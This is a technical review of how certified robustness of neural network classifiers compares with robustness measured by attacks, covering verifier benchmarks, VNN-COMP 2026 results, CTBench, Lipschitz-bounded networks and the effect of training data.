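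The number of test images limits the precision of certified accuracy. Li and colleagues used 100 images for deterministic verifiers and 500 for most smoothing experiments. If the true certified accuracy is 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 100 images, four with 500, and one with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable than these margins suggest when every verifier runs on the same network and images.

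Time limits matter most for exact methods. Li and colleagues set a limit of 60 seconds per image so that each method could finish all 14 CIFAR-10 networks in about a day on a machine with one Tesla T4 graphics card. They counted a time-out as a failure, so a score of 0% in their results can mean that a method was too loose or too slow. A faster card could raise the score of a method that was too slow.

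For smoothing, evaluators choose the confidence level and the number of noisy copies. Li and colleagues used the customary 100,000 copies and 0.1% chance of error per certificate. Over 500 images, the chance of at least one false certificate could be up to 39%, but the expected number is at most 0.5, so certified accuracy hardly changes.

The number of copies has a larger effect. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Zhenpeng Li (2026) smoothed language models that decide from a text description whether a network connection is an attack. These models are slow to run, so Li used only 200 copies, at the same 0.1% error rate. A class then needs at least 123 of the 200 votes (61.5%) to be certified at all, whereas 50.5% is enough with 100,000 copies. Even 200 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.83σ.

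At σ = 0.25, the lowest noise level in the study, that ceiling is 0.46. The smallest median radius Li reports is about 0.45. If that median was measured at σ = 0.25, at least half of the connections received nearly unanimous votes, and the median mainly reflects the number of copies.

Li's study also shows how much a baseline's training matters. The method adds noise only to features that an attacker can control, such as packet sizes and port numbers. It beat ordinary smoothing, which adds noise to every feature, by up to 72 percentage points when the baseline's network had not been trained on that kind of noise. When it had, the lead on one dataset was 4 to 19 points.

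Extra training data can raise a model's score without any change to its design or robustness proof, as generated images did for BRONet. A ranking that mixes results with and without extra data therefore partly reflects differences in training data.

#### Unlike denominators

Two percentages may also be calculated over different sets of inputs. The attack success rate in Li's traffic study covers only malicious connections that the classifier has labelled correctly, because the attacker starts from one of these. Certified accuracy, as usually defined, covers all test inputs.

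Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 malicious connections correctly, an attack succeeds on 20 of those 80, and a verifier certifies 50. Empirical robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 50% over all 100 connections, so the gap is 10 points. Comparing certified accuracy with the attack's 75% failure rate would give a gap of 25 points, because that rate covers only the 80 correctly classified connections.

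The published traffic figures also come from different models. Li cites earlier work in which attacks on language-model classifiers had success rates above 60%, so fewer than 40% of the correctly labelled connections were still labelled correctly after the attack. The smoothed classifiers certify between 55% and 100% on two datasets. Subtracting the certified figure from the empirical one would give a negative gap, which is impossible for a single classifier measured on one set of inputs.

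### The survey's toolbox and the public leaderboards

Li and colleagues released their code as *VeriGauge*, a Secure Learning Lab toolbox that runs more than 20 verification and training methods through a common interface. They used the inventors' own code where it was available and otherwise rewrote the method until it matched the published performance. The toolbox lets researchers compare methods on the same networks, images and hardware.

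Their online leaderboard instead lists the certified accuracies that papers report, so the entries come from different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench because such figures are hard to compare. Probabilistic certificates must have a confidence of at least 99.9% to be listed, but no similar rule makes the deterministic entries uniform.

The leaderboard continued to grow after the survey's cut-off in August 2022. CC-IBP, published in 2024, now leads the MNIST list at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which is evidence that the leaderboard was maintained into 2024, but not that it has been maintained since. Researchers can propose additions to the site's trend curves by editing a file. There is weaker evidence that the toolbox is maintained, since its documentation names Linyi Li, the survey's first author, as current maintainer but still cites the 2020 version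 of the survey. Readers looking for the current record may also need to check recent papers.

RobustBench, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the main leaderboard for networks tested by attack. It includes a "model zoo" from which anyone can download the networks, so other researchers can try a new attack or verifier on the same weights. Its standard score comes from AutoAttack, and it marks entries that used extra data.

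RobustBench excludes classifiers whose predictions involve randomness, because randomness can make an attack look weaker than it is. This rules out smoothed classifiers, which have achieved many of the best certified results. In February 2026, an index of software projects showed that RobustBench's code had last changed 11 months earlier, so its rankings may also lag behind the literature.

### VNN-COMP

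VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark should total no more than six hours.

In VNN-COMP, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a time-out or "unknown" scores zero. A wrong answer thus cancels 15 correct ones, and guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, and add up the scores across benchmarks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that the organisers dropped the speed bonus that year and split the competition into two tracks. The regular track includes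 benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track includes the others that receive at least one vote.

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Some concern small perturbations of images, but others ask whether an aircraft controller gives safe advice, whether a predicted power-grid setting respects physical limits, or whether a chatbot filter recognises rephrased versions of a question. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

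| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
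| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes many of its failures to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

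α,β-CROWN also won in 2024 and 2025, but the places below it change a good deal. NeuralSAT was eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues note that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped fifth and sixth place in 2025.

Vibecheck's second place is remarkable for a first entry written with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 92% of the instances, against 94% for the winner, and took or shared first place on 15 benchmarks. It mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised linear bounds and branch and bound. Its clean record is some evidence that its proofs are sound, because it includes correct answers to all 100 instances of Manino's 3-SAT benchmark, where the organisers know the answers in advance.

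#### How scores and instances solved diverge

Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished below both. It entered only 11 benchmarks, and all benchmarks carry equal weight. A correct answer is worth up to 8.3 points in the final score on the smallest benchmark, which has 12 instances, but 0.09 points on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of all instances, so it dominates any count of instances solved.

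Penalties can outweigh good performance. NeuralSAT solved 89% of safeNLP, but 86 penalties brought its points there below zero, and the organisers gave it a benchmark score of 0. Had it returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89 and overtaken PyRAT for third place by about one point. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also lost points to a penalty on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but a single wrong answer left it with 83 points to Vibecheck's 100.

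Rescaling by the best tool's score also makes each score depend on the competitors. ACT's claimed proofs of all 200 vision-transformer instances reduced α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 with the same 123 proofs.

#### Why the scores are not certified accuracies

A random sample of test images is a poor basis for a competition, because many of the images are too easy to show differences between the tools. SuperSimple, which runs only an attack and linear bounds, solved 46% of the regular track. Benchmark designers therefore often remove images that plain CROWN can prove safe and, as in the vision transformer benchmark, images that an attack can break. ReLUSplitter instead makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting the network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons.

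After such filtering, the share of instances proved can exceed the network's clean accuracy, which is the upper limit for true certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the vision-transformer instances, although the two networks correctly classify an average of only 61.0% of unaltered test images (59.78% and 62.21%).

To convert such a score into certified accuracy, readers need to know how many images the designers removed and why they removed each one. Suppose the designers start with 1,000 test images and keep 100 hard ones, and a tool proves 60 of those robust. Certified accuracy is 56% if 500 of the 900 removed images were easy to prove robust, but only 11% if 50 were.

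## The gap on one network: unsafe or only unproved

An image that survives every attack tried but has no proof of robustness may be safe, or it may have an adversarial example that nobody has found. The size of this undecided group depends mostly on the training method. The survey by Li and colleagues still has the widest comparison.

### The survey's fourteen networks

Li and colleagues took seven network designs for CIFAR-10, three fully connected and four convolutional, ranging from 50 to about 200,000 neurons. They trained each design twice for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP. They ran 17 verifiers on the same 100 test images, allowing 60 seconds per image, and attacked the images with 100 steps of PGD from random starting points. In the table, "certified" means the best result from any verifier, and all figures are percentages.

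| Design | Adversarial training: clean | PGD | Certified | CROWN-IBP training: clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A (smallest) | 33 | 22 | 19 | 31 | 28 | 27 |
| Fully connected B | 37 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Fully connected C | 26 | 19 | 0 | 39 | 34 | 30 |
| Convolutional A | 44 | 34 | 8 | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Convolutional B | 53 | 33 | 1 | 48 | 39 | 36 |
| Convolutional C | 52 | 36 | 0 | 46 | 40 | 38 |
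| Convolutional D (largest) | 66 | 41 | 0 | 46 | 31 | 28 |

The contrast is sharpest on the largest design. After adversarial training, 41% of the images survived PGD, but none of the 17 verifiers could prove any image safe. After CROWN-IBP training, 31% survived PGD and IBP proved 28% safe. The CROWN-IBP bound certified 25%, a duality-based method certified 5%, and the other 14 verifiers certified none.

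Across all seven designs, images survived PGD in 208 cases on the adversarially trained networks, and the best verifier proved 35 of these robust (17%). On the networks trained with CROWN-IBP, it proved 218 of 232 (94%).

The attack results don't distinguish the two versions of convolutional network A, which both have a PGD score of 34%. In the CROWN-IBP version, every image that survives the attack is also proved robust, so its true robust accuracy on these 100 images is exactly 34%. For the adversarially trained version, it could be anywhere from 8% to 34%.

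### Splitting the 13 points

On the largest design, the best attack score of either version (41%) is 13 points above the best certified score (28%). These figures belong to different networks, and the CROWN-IBP network's own PGD score of 31% splits the difference into two parts:

41 − 28 = (41 − 31) + (31 − 28) = 10 + 3.

Ten points of the gap are accuracy under attack that was lost by training with CROWN-IBP instead of adversarial training. Only three points are images that the CROWN-IBP network classified correctly under attack but that were not proved robust.

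The ten points are a difference between two upper bounds, though. True robust accuracy on the sample lies between 0% and 41% for the adversarially trained network and between 28% and 31% for the CROWN-IBP network. Switching to CROWN-IBP may therefore have lowered true robust accuracy by up to 13 points or raised it by up to 31.

The sample of only 100 images also limits the conclusions. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 points for p = 41% and n = 100. A 95% interval around the adversarially trained network's gap of 41 points therefore runs from about 31 to 51. For the CROWN-IBP network's gap of 3 points, an exact binomial interval runs from 0.6 to 8.5. These intervals are far apart, so the main finding, that adversarial training left far more images undecided than CROWN-IBP did, holds despite the small sample.

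The ten-point loss is much less certain. If the two PGD scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be 6.8 points, and a difference of ten would be unremarkable. The scores came from the same images, which probably makes the standard error smaller, but how much smaller depends on how many images the networks differed on, and the published table gives only totals. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if they differed on only ten images, all in favour of adversarial training, but it could easily produce the result if they differed on forty, with 25 in its favour and 15 against.

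The other designs don't show this loss. CROWN-IBP training gave a higher PGD score than adversarial training on five of the seven designs and an equal score on a sixth. This is odd, since adversarial training is designed specifically to make networks withstand PGD. One possible reason is that the CROWN-IBP networks had 200 passes through the data, while the adversarially trained networks had 40.

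### Are the survivors of an attack safe?

The best evidence comes from networks small enough for exact search. On the smallest adversarially trained network, 22 images survived PGD, and two complete verifiers that work differently each proved 19 of them safe. If neither verifier ran out of time, the other three images have adversarial examples that PGD missed. The scores don't show whether either did, but at least 19 of the 22 survivors were safe. The same proportion on the largest network would make about 35 of its 41 survivors safe, though that is a long extrapolation from 50 neurons to 200,000.

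A cleaner case is the safeNLP benchmark from the 2026 verification competition. It uses two sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each, which the designers had trained adversarially with PGD. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 safe and finding counterexamples for the other 662. SuperSimple, whose only attack is PGD, found all 662 counterexamples, so every instance where PGD failed to find one was safe. However, each input has only 30 values, so PGD had a much smaller space to search than it has on an image.

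SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, supports the opposite conclusion. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide adversarial examples, but the benchmark shows that a network can look robust to PGD and still have many of them.

Li and colleagues also report that, on small and medium networks, empirical defences rank in the same order by certified robustness as by robustness to strong attacks. Most of the 41% on the largest adversarially trained network is probably real robustness. But nobody has proved it for any of the 100 images, and PGD alone is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

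### Certifiably trained networks since the survey

Later certified training methods have made the gap at 8/255 very small. The BRONet paper by Lai and colleagues includes figures from earlier papers for comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an IBP network had 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, a TAPS network 34.8% and 34.6%, and a SABR network 35.7% and 35.3%. At 2/255 the gaps were larger, at 3.2 points for both SABR and STAPS.

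Mao and colleagues measured the same quantity on the CTBench networks. They attacked the certifiably trained networks with PGD and with the counterexample search built into MN-BaB, and counted an image as broken if either succeeded. The table gives the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
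|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| SABR | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| TAPS | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.65 | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

For most of these networks, true robust accuracy is now known precisely enough for practical purposes. For the IBP network at 2/255, it is between 55.99% and 56.10%.

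A small gap is not evidence that a network is good, since a classifier that always gives the same label has a gap of zero. MTL-IBP has the largest gap in the table, 3.28 points at 2/255, but it is certainly more robust than the IBP network there, because its certified accuracy of 64.41% is above the IBP network's accuracy under attack. At 8/255, either MTL-IBP or SABR could be more robust, because MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy lies between 35.41% and 36.02% and SABR's between 35.34% and 36.11%.

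Mao and colleagues also trained the same architecture adversarially, so the survey's split can be repeated on much larger samples. The next table compares EDAC, the stronger of their two adversarial methods, with MTL-IBP, which had the highest certified accuracy in all three settings. The first row repeats the survey's result for its largest design.

| Setting | Adversarial network under attack | Certifiably trained network under attack | Certified | Lost through training | Left unproved |
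|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 31 | 28 | 10 | 3 |
| CTBench, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.48 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 6.46 | 0.61 |
| CTBench, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.42 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 4.73 | 3.28 |
| CTBench, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 4.67 | 0.76 |

At a radius of 8/255, missing proofs now account for less than a tenth of the difference. At 2/255 they account for about two fifths, so better verifiers could still narrow it.

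The "lost through training" column depends on the adversarial method chosen for comparison. At 8/255, plain PGD training reached 35.93% under AutoAttack, slightly less than MTL-IBP's 36.02%. By that comparison, certified training lost no accuracy under attack, but it lost 24 points of clean accuracy. The true robust accuracy of CTBench's adversarially trained networks is also as undecided as that of the survey's, so at 8/255 the EDAC network's figure could in principle be anywhere up to 42.48%.

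The gap at small radii has started to widen again as certified training improves. At 2/255, Konstantin Kaulen's standard network has a higher certified accuracy than CTBench's MTL-IBP network, but the share of test images that α,β-CROWN left undecided was twice the 3.28% in the table. On his wider network, it was more than four times that figure. Kaulen regards complete verification as a growing bottleneck, because gains in certified training are of little use if verifiers cannot finish the proofs.

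### The hard instances in VNN-COMP 2026

Kaulen turned his six networks into a competition benchmark of 60 instances by sampling ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had needed. For each network, two images had taken under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, and three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, while the other three had timed out. This left 18 instances undecided at the start.

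When the answers of all the tools in Ladner and colleagues' results are combined, 27 instances have a proof, 12 have a counterexample, and 21 remain open. α,β-CROWN proved all 27, so the other tools added none. Kaulen deliberately chose many difficult images, so the 35% left open is not an estimate of the gap on these networks.

Some of the 21 instances are open only because the competition's time limit was shorter. α,β-CROWN had already settled at least three of them in its longer run, since at most 18 had timed out before. The running times suggest that the instances appear in order of difficulty within each network. If so, six of the 21 already had an answer and the other 15 have never had one.

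If the ordering is the same, the tools settled three of the 18 former time-outs, all by finding counterexamples. Vibecheck found all three in under ten seconds each, and on one of them it was the only tool to succeed. So an image that a leading verifier failed to decide in 1,000 seconds can be unsafe, with an adversarial example that a different attack finds within seconds.

The other 15 may still be safe, since counterexamples were likely to come before proofs. A lucky attack can show within seconds that an image is unsafe, but showing that an image is safe requires a complete proof, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to produce one with more time.

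### Lipschitz-bounded and smoothed networks

Lai and colleagues' comparison reports attack and certified accuracy for their own BRONet under different norms, which makes the row easy to misread. The network scored 68.8% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Its certified accuracies are 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Subtracting the first certified figure from the first attack score gives −1.8 points, which would be impossible if both referred to the same set of perturbations.

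A fair comparison requires converting the norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 111/255 to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so it is at most 42.5% at 111/255. With this certificate, the gap between empirical and certified accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 is therefore at least 26 points. For perturbations of 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is four times as large, and the certificate would probably cover almost no images. A verifier designed for ℓ∞ might certify more images.

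Lai and colleagues also attacked a smaller version, BRONet-M, in the norm of its certificates. On CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 81.1%, the results were:

| ℓ2 radius | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 76.1% | 69.9% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 69.7% | 55.3% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 62.6% | 40.4% | 22.2 |

At the largest radius, the gap was 16.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.2 on Tiny ImageNet. These gaps are much wider than those of IBP-trained networks, even though its designers built the network to be provable. The norms differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Tripling the radius widened the gap, lowering accuracy under attack by 13.5 points and certified accuracy by 29.5. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the worst-case rate, and this assumption lowers certified accuracy more as the distance grows. Some of the undecided images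 may still have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Separating the two explanations would require a tighter verifier, but the published comparison includes only the margin test and the attack.

Lai and colleagues take it as a sign that the certificates are correct that every attack score exceeds the matching certified accuracy. This check is weak because, at 36/255, faulty certificates on a few per cent of the images would not change which total is higher. Checking whether an attack broke any individual certified image would be much stronger.

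For smoothed networks, Li and colleagues note a visible gap between the radius that smoothing can certify and the radius at which attacks succeed, but their survey's tables of smoothed classifiers have no attack scores from which to calculate it. The gap is also more awkward to measure because an attacker has to change the majority vote over many noisy copies of the input rather than one prediction.

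A better proof on the same network can still show that some of the images in the gap were safe but unproved. When Li and colleagues applied double sampling to a smoothed MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 12/255, certified accuracy rose by nine points to 60.0%. At least nine points of the images that the standard proof left uncertified were therefore safe, apart from the certificates' small error rate. With consistency training, certified accuracy rose from 62.7% to 67.5%. The first classifier's clean accuracy was 99.1%, so 39 points remain uncertified even with the better proof. Without an attack score, it is unclear how many of those images are unsafe.

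## The gap between the best certified and the best empirically robust networks

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, certified training has almost closed the gap between a single network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but these networks correctly classify far fewer images under attack than the best adversarially trained networks. The gap between the best certified accuracy and the best empirical robust accuracy at this radius has grown since 2022.

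### The records of August 2022

Li and colleagues' leaderboard covers peer-reviewed results up to 1 August 2022. The table gives the best certified accuracy in eight of the leaderboard's settings, and the best result with a deterministic certificate.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best certified | Best deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93.20% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 68.2% | 60.5% |
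| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.06% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.6% | 59.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 81% | none in the top five |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 38.2% | none |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 45% | none |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2 | 30.4% | none |

Li and colleagues called the MNIST figure remarkable. They were much less satisfied with CIFAR-10, where they compared the certified results with a clean accuracy of over 90% and an accuracy of over 65% under strong attacks. By that comparison, the gap between the best certified and the best empirically robust networks at 8/255 is about 25 points. The leaderboard lists no attack scores, so the gap for the other settings can't be calculated from it.

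The real record at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was at least 81%, because the certificates at 0.25 also cover that radius.

### The records in late 2026

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the leading empirical result. Its best CIFAR-10 network kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points more than the previous record. Brau and colleagues still described it as the state of the art in October 2026.

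RobustBench also accepts verifiably robust networks and lists one from the inventors of CROWN-IBP, but it ranks every entry by its accuracy under attack. The highest certified accuracies therefore have to come from individual papers, and the figures below are best read as minimums.

| Setting | Best certified | Certificate | Clean | Extra data | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 93.95% (CTBench) | deterministic | at least 98.5% | none | no fair comparison |
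| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68.2% (2022 leaderboard) | probabilistic | – | – | at least 74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 66.04% (Kaulen's standard network) | deterministic | 83.54% | none reported | at least 74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40.39% (SortNet) | deterministic | – | none reported | 74%, with 300 million generated images |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 28.35% (Kaulen's wide network) | deterministic | 41.89% | none reported | 33.16% (EDAC in CTBench) |
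| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 81.7% (LipNeXt) | deterministic | 92.7% | generated images | no fair comparison |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | about 40% (converted from ℓ2) | probabilistic | – | ready-made denoiser | no fair comparison |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | 64% (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | probabilistic | – | ready-made denoiser | no fair comparison |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 2 | 40% (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | probabilistic | – | ready-made denoiser | no fair comparison |

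Two entries are inferences. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network for a radius of 8/255, but if it classifies an image correctly under attacks of that size, it should also do so under attacks a quarter as large. The best accuracy under attack at 2/255 must therefore be at least about 74%, and a network trained for that smaller radius would probably score much higher. For ImageNet, an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.52, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 2 covers it. The ImageNet results of Hedayatnia and colleagues rest on only 100 images.

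At ℓ2 radius 36/255, the only accuracy under attack available for a comparable network is BRONet-M's 76.1%. LipNeXt has a higher certified accuracy of 81.7%, which means no attack within the radius can push its accuracy below that figure. The best empirical robust accuracy is therefore above 81.7%, and the gap at this radius could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 18 points.

### Wider at 8/255, unclear elsewhere

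At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the gap between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy grew from about 25 points at the time of the survey to about 34 points later. The best accuracy under attack rose by up to 9 points, while the best certified accuracy rose by about a third of a point. This is the only setting with a usable comparison at both dates.

At 2/255, the best deterministic certified accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.04%, still below the best probabilistic result of 68.2%. The gap between the best certified and the best empirically robust networks at this radius is at least 6 points. Tiny ImageNet has the smallest measured gap, 4.8 points, mostly because little effort went into the empirical side of this comparison. Both of its networks are small and were trained without generated images.

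Progress on ℓ2 certificates was faster, but it largely replaced probabilistic certificates with deterministic ones. The deterministic record at radius 36/255 rose from 59.16% to 81.7%, only enough to match what smoothing had achieved by 2022. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing improved from 45% to 64%, too large a difference to be explained by the sampling error of a 100-image test.

Without generated data, the deterministic ℓ2 gains are smaller and depend on the radius. Hu and colleagues list results for earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10:

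| Network | Year | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 2026 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

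A network from 2022 still leads at the larger radius, 108/255. Later designs are somewhat less robust at that radius but more accurate on unaltered and slightly perturbed images.

### Would better verifiers close the gap?

Even a perfect verifier would leave most of the gap for the networks with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. The ℓ∞-distance network with 40.06% certified accuracy classifies 54.30% of unaltered images correctly, so a perfect verifier could add at most 14 points. That would leave it almost 20 points short of the best empirical robust accuracy, 74%. For MTL-IBP, the best of the CTBench networks at this radius, a perfect verifier could add less than one point.

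If a better verifier could handle the 74% network and confirmed most of its robustness, the gap would largely disappear without any new training method. This is a distant prospect, because the networks that lead the empirical rankings are far too large for exact verification.

Loose bounds explain more of the ℓ2 shortfall. The margin test left 22 percentage points undecided on BRONet-M at a radius of 108/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 11 points above its certified accuracy at 36/255, so up to 11% of the test images could be safe but uncertified because the Lipschitz bound is too coarse.

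### Do certified networks lack capacity?

Networks under a robustness constraint may be unable to represent a function that is both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this by trying to make 1-Lipschitz networks memorise the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one for 3,000 epochs with a large-margin loss and without the usual random crops and flips.

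Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, seven times the usual 36/255. The constraint therefore did not stop the networks from separating the 50,000 training images by wide margins. However, both failed to generalise and did much worse on test images at every radius.

In another experiment, Prach and Lampert changed only the loss used to train a 1-Lipschitz architecture. One loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy, and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can generalise well or be robust on its training data, but nobody has yet trained it to do both.

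The measurements are compatible with those of Lai and colleagues, although this result seems to contradict their argument that Lipschitz networks have inherently limited complexity and cannot give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues never saw a margin above 2.0, but a certified radius of 1 needs a margin of only 1.41. Prach and Lampert also limit their conclusion to the amount of data now available, and expect larger networks to help once the training set is several orders of magnitude bigger.

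The LipNeXt results suggest that the bottleneck depends on the dataset. Enlarging the network lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 but raised it on ImageNet, which has far more images. The drop on CIFAR-10 would be expected if the network already had more capacity than the data could use.

None of these experiments included networks trained with interval bounds, which lose over 20 points of clean accuracy even at 2/255. The memorisation test would be worth repeating on them. If they could not fit their own training images robustly, limited capacity would explain the ℓ∞ gap much better than it explains the ℓ2 gap.

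### Data and compute

The two records at 8/255 come from networks trained with very different resources. According to Brau and colleagues, the 74% network was trained on 300 million unique images from a diffusion model, using more than 10²¹ floating-point operations. The certified networks at this radius apparently used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The gap looks much smaller among networks trained without extra images. EDAC reached 42.48% under AutoAttack in CTBench, and the 2017 network from Mądry's group reached 44.04%, about 2 and 4 points above SortNet's certified 40.39%. Newer adversarial training methods probably do better on the same images, so the gap on equal data is at least 4 points. The 30 points between 44% and 74% came from some mixture of generated images, larger networks and better training, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

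#### What more data buys a certified network

Prach and Lampert measured how the amount of training data affects certified accuracy. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points.

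Extra computation on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Given enough training, the convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well, although convolutions help a lot in ordinary image classification. Both findings suggest that data matters more than network design here.

Certified accuracy can't keep rising for long by 5 points with every doubling of the training data. Going from 50,000 images to 300 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings, which would add more than 60 points to a network that already certifies over 60%. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy barely improves when data is very scarce, then rises steadily with each doubling, then levels off as it nears 100%. CIFAR-10 was still on the steep part, and the trend continued when they added generated images.

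Results from other groups also favour data over design. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images, for networks of the same size:

| Network | Radius | Without | With | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | 36/255 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | 108/255 | 42.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |
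| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 108/255 | 43.3% | 54.9% | 11.6 |

Lai and colleagues also used generated images to train networks with seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3% across the seven methods. This spread of about 2 points is roughly a quarter of what BRONet gained from the generated images. On ImageNet, BRONet gained only about 3 points from generated images.

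All of these measurements concern ℓ2 certificates. The most important unknown in explaining the 34-point gap is whether more data would improve ℓ∞ certified accuracy at 8/255 as much. If it rose 5 points per doubling, about seven doublings, or six million images, would bring it to 74%. But there's little reason to trust that rate so far outside the setting where Prach and Lampert measured it, and the interval-trained networks may be limited by their own constraint first.

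#### The limits of scaling adversarial training

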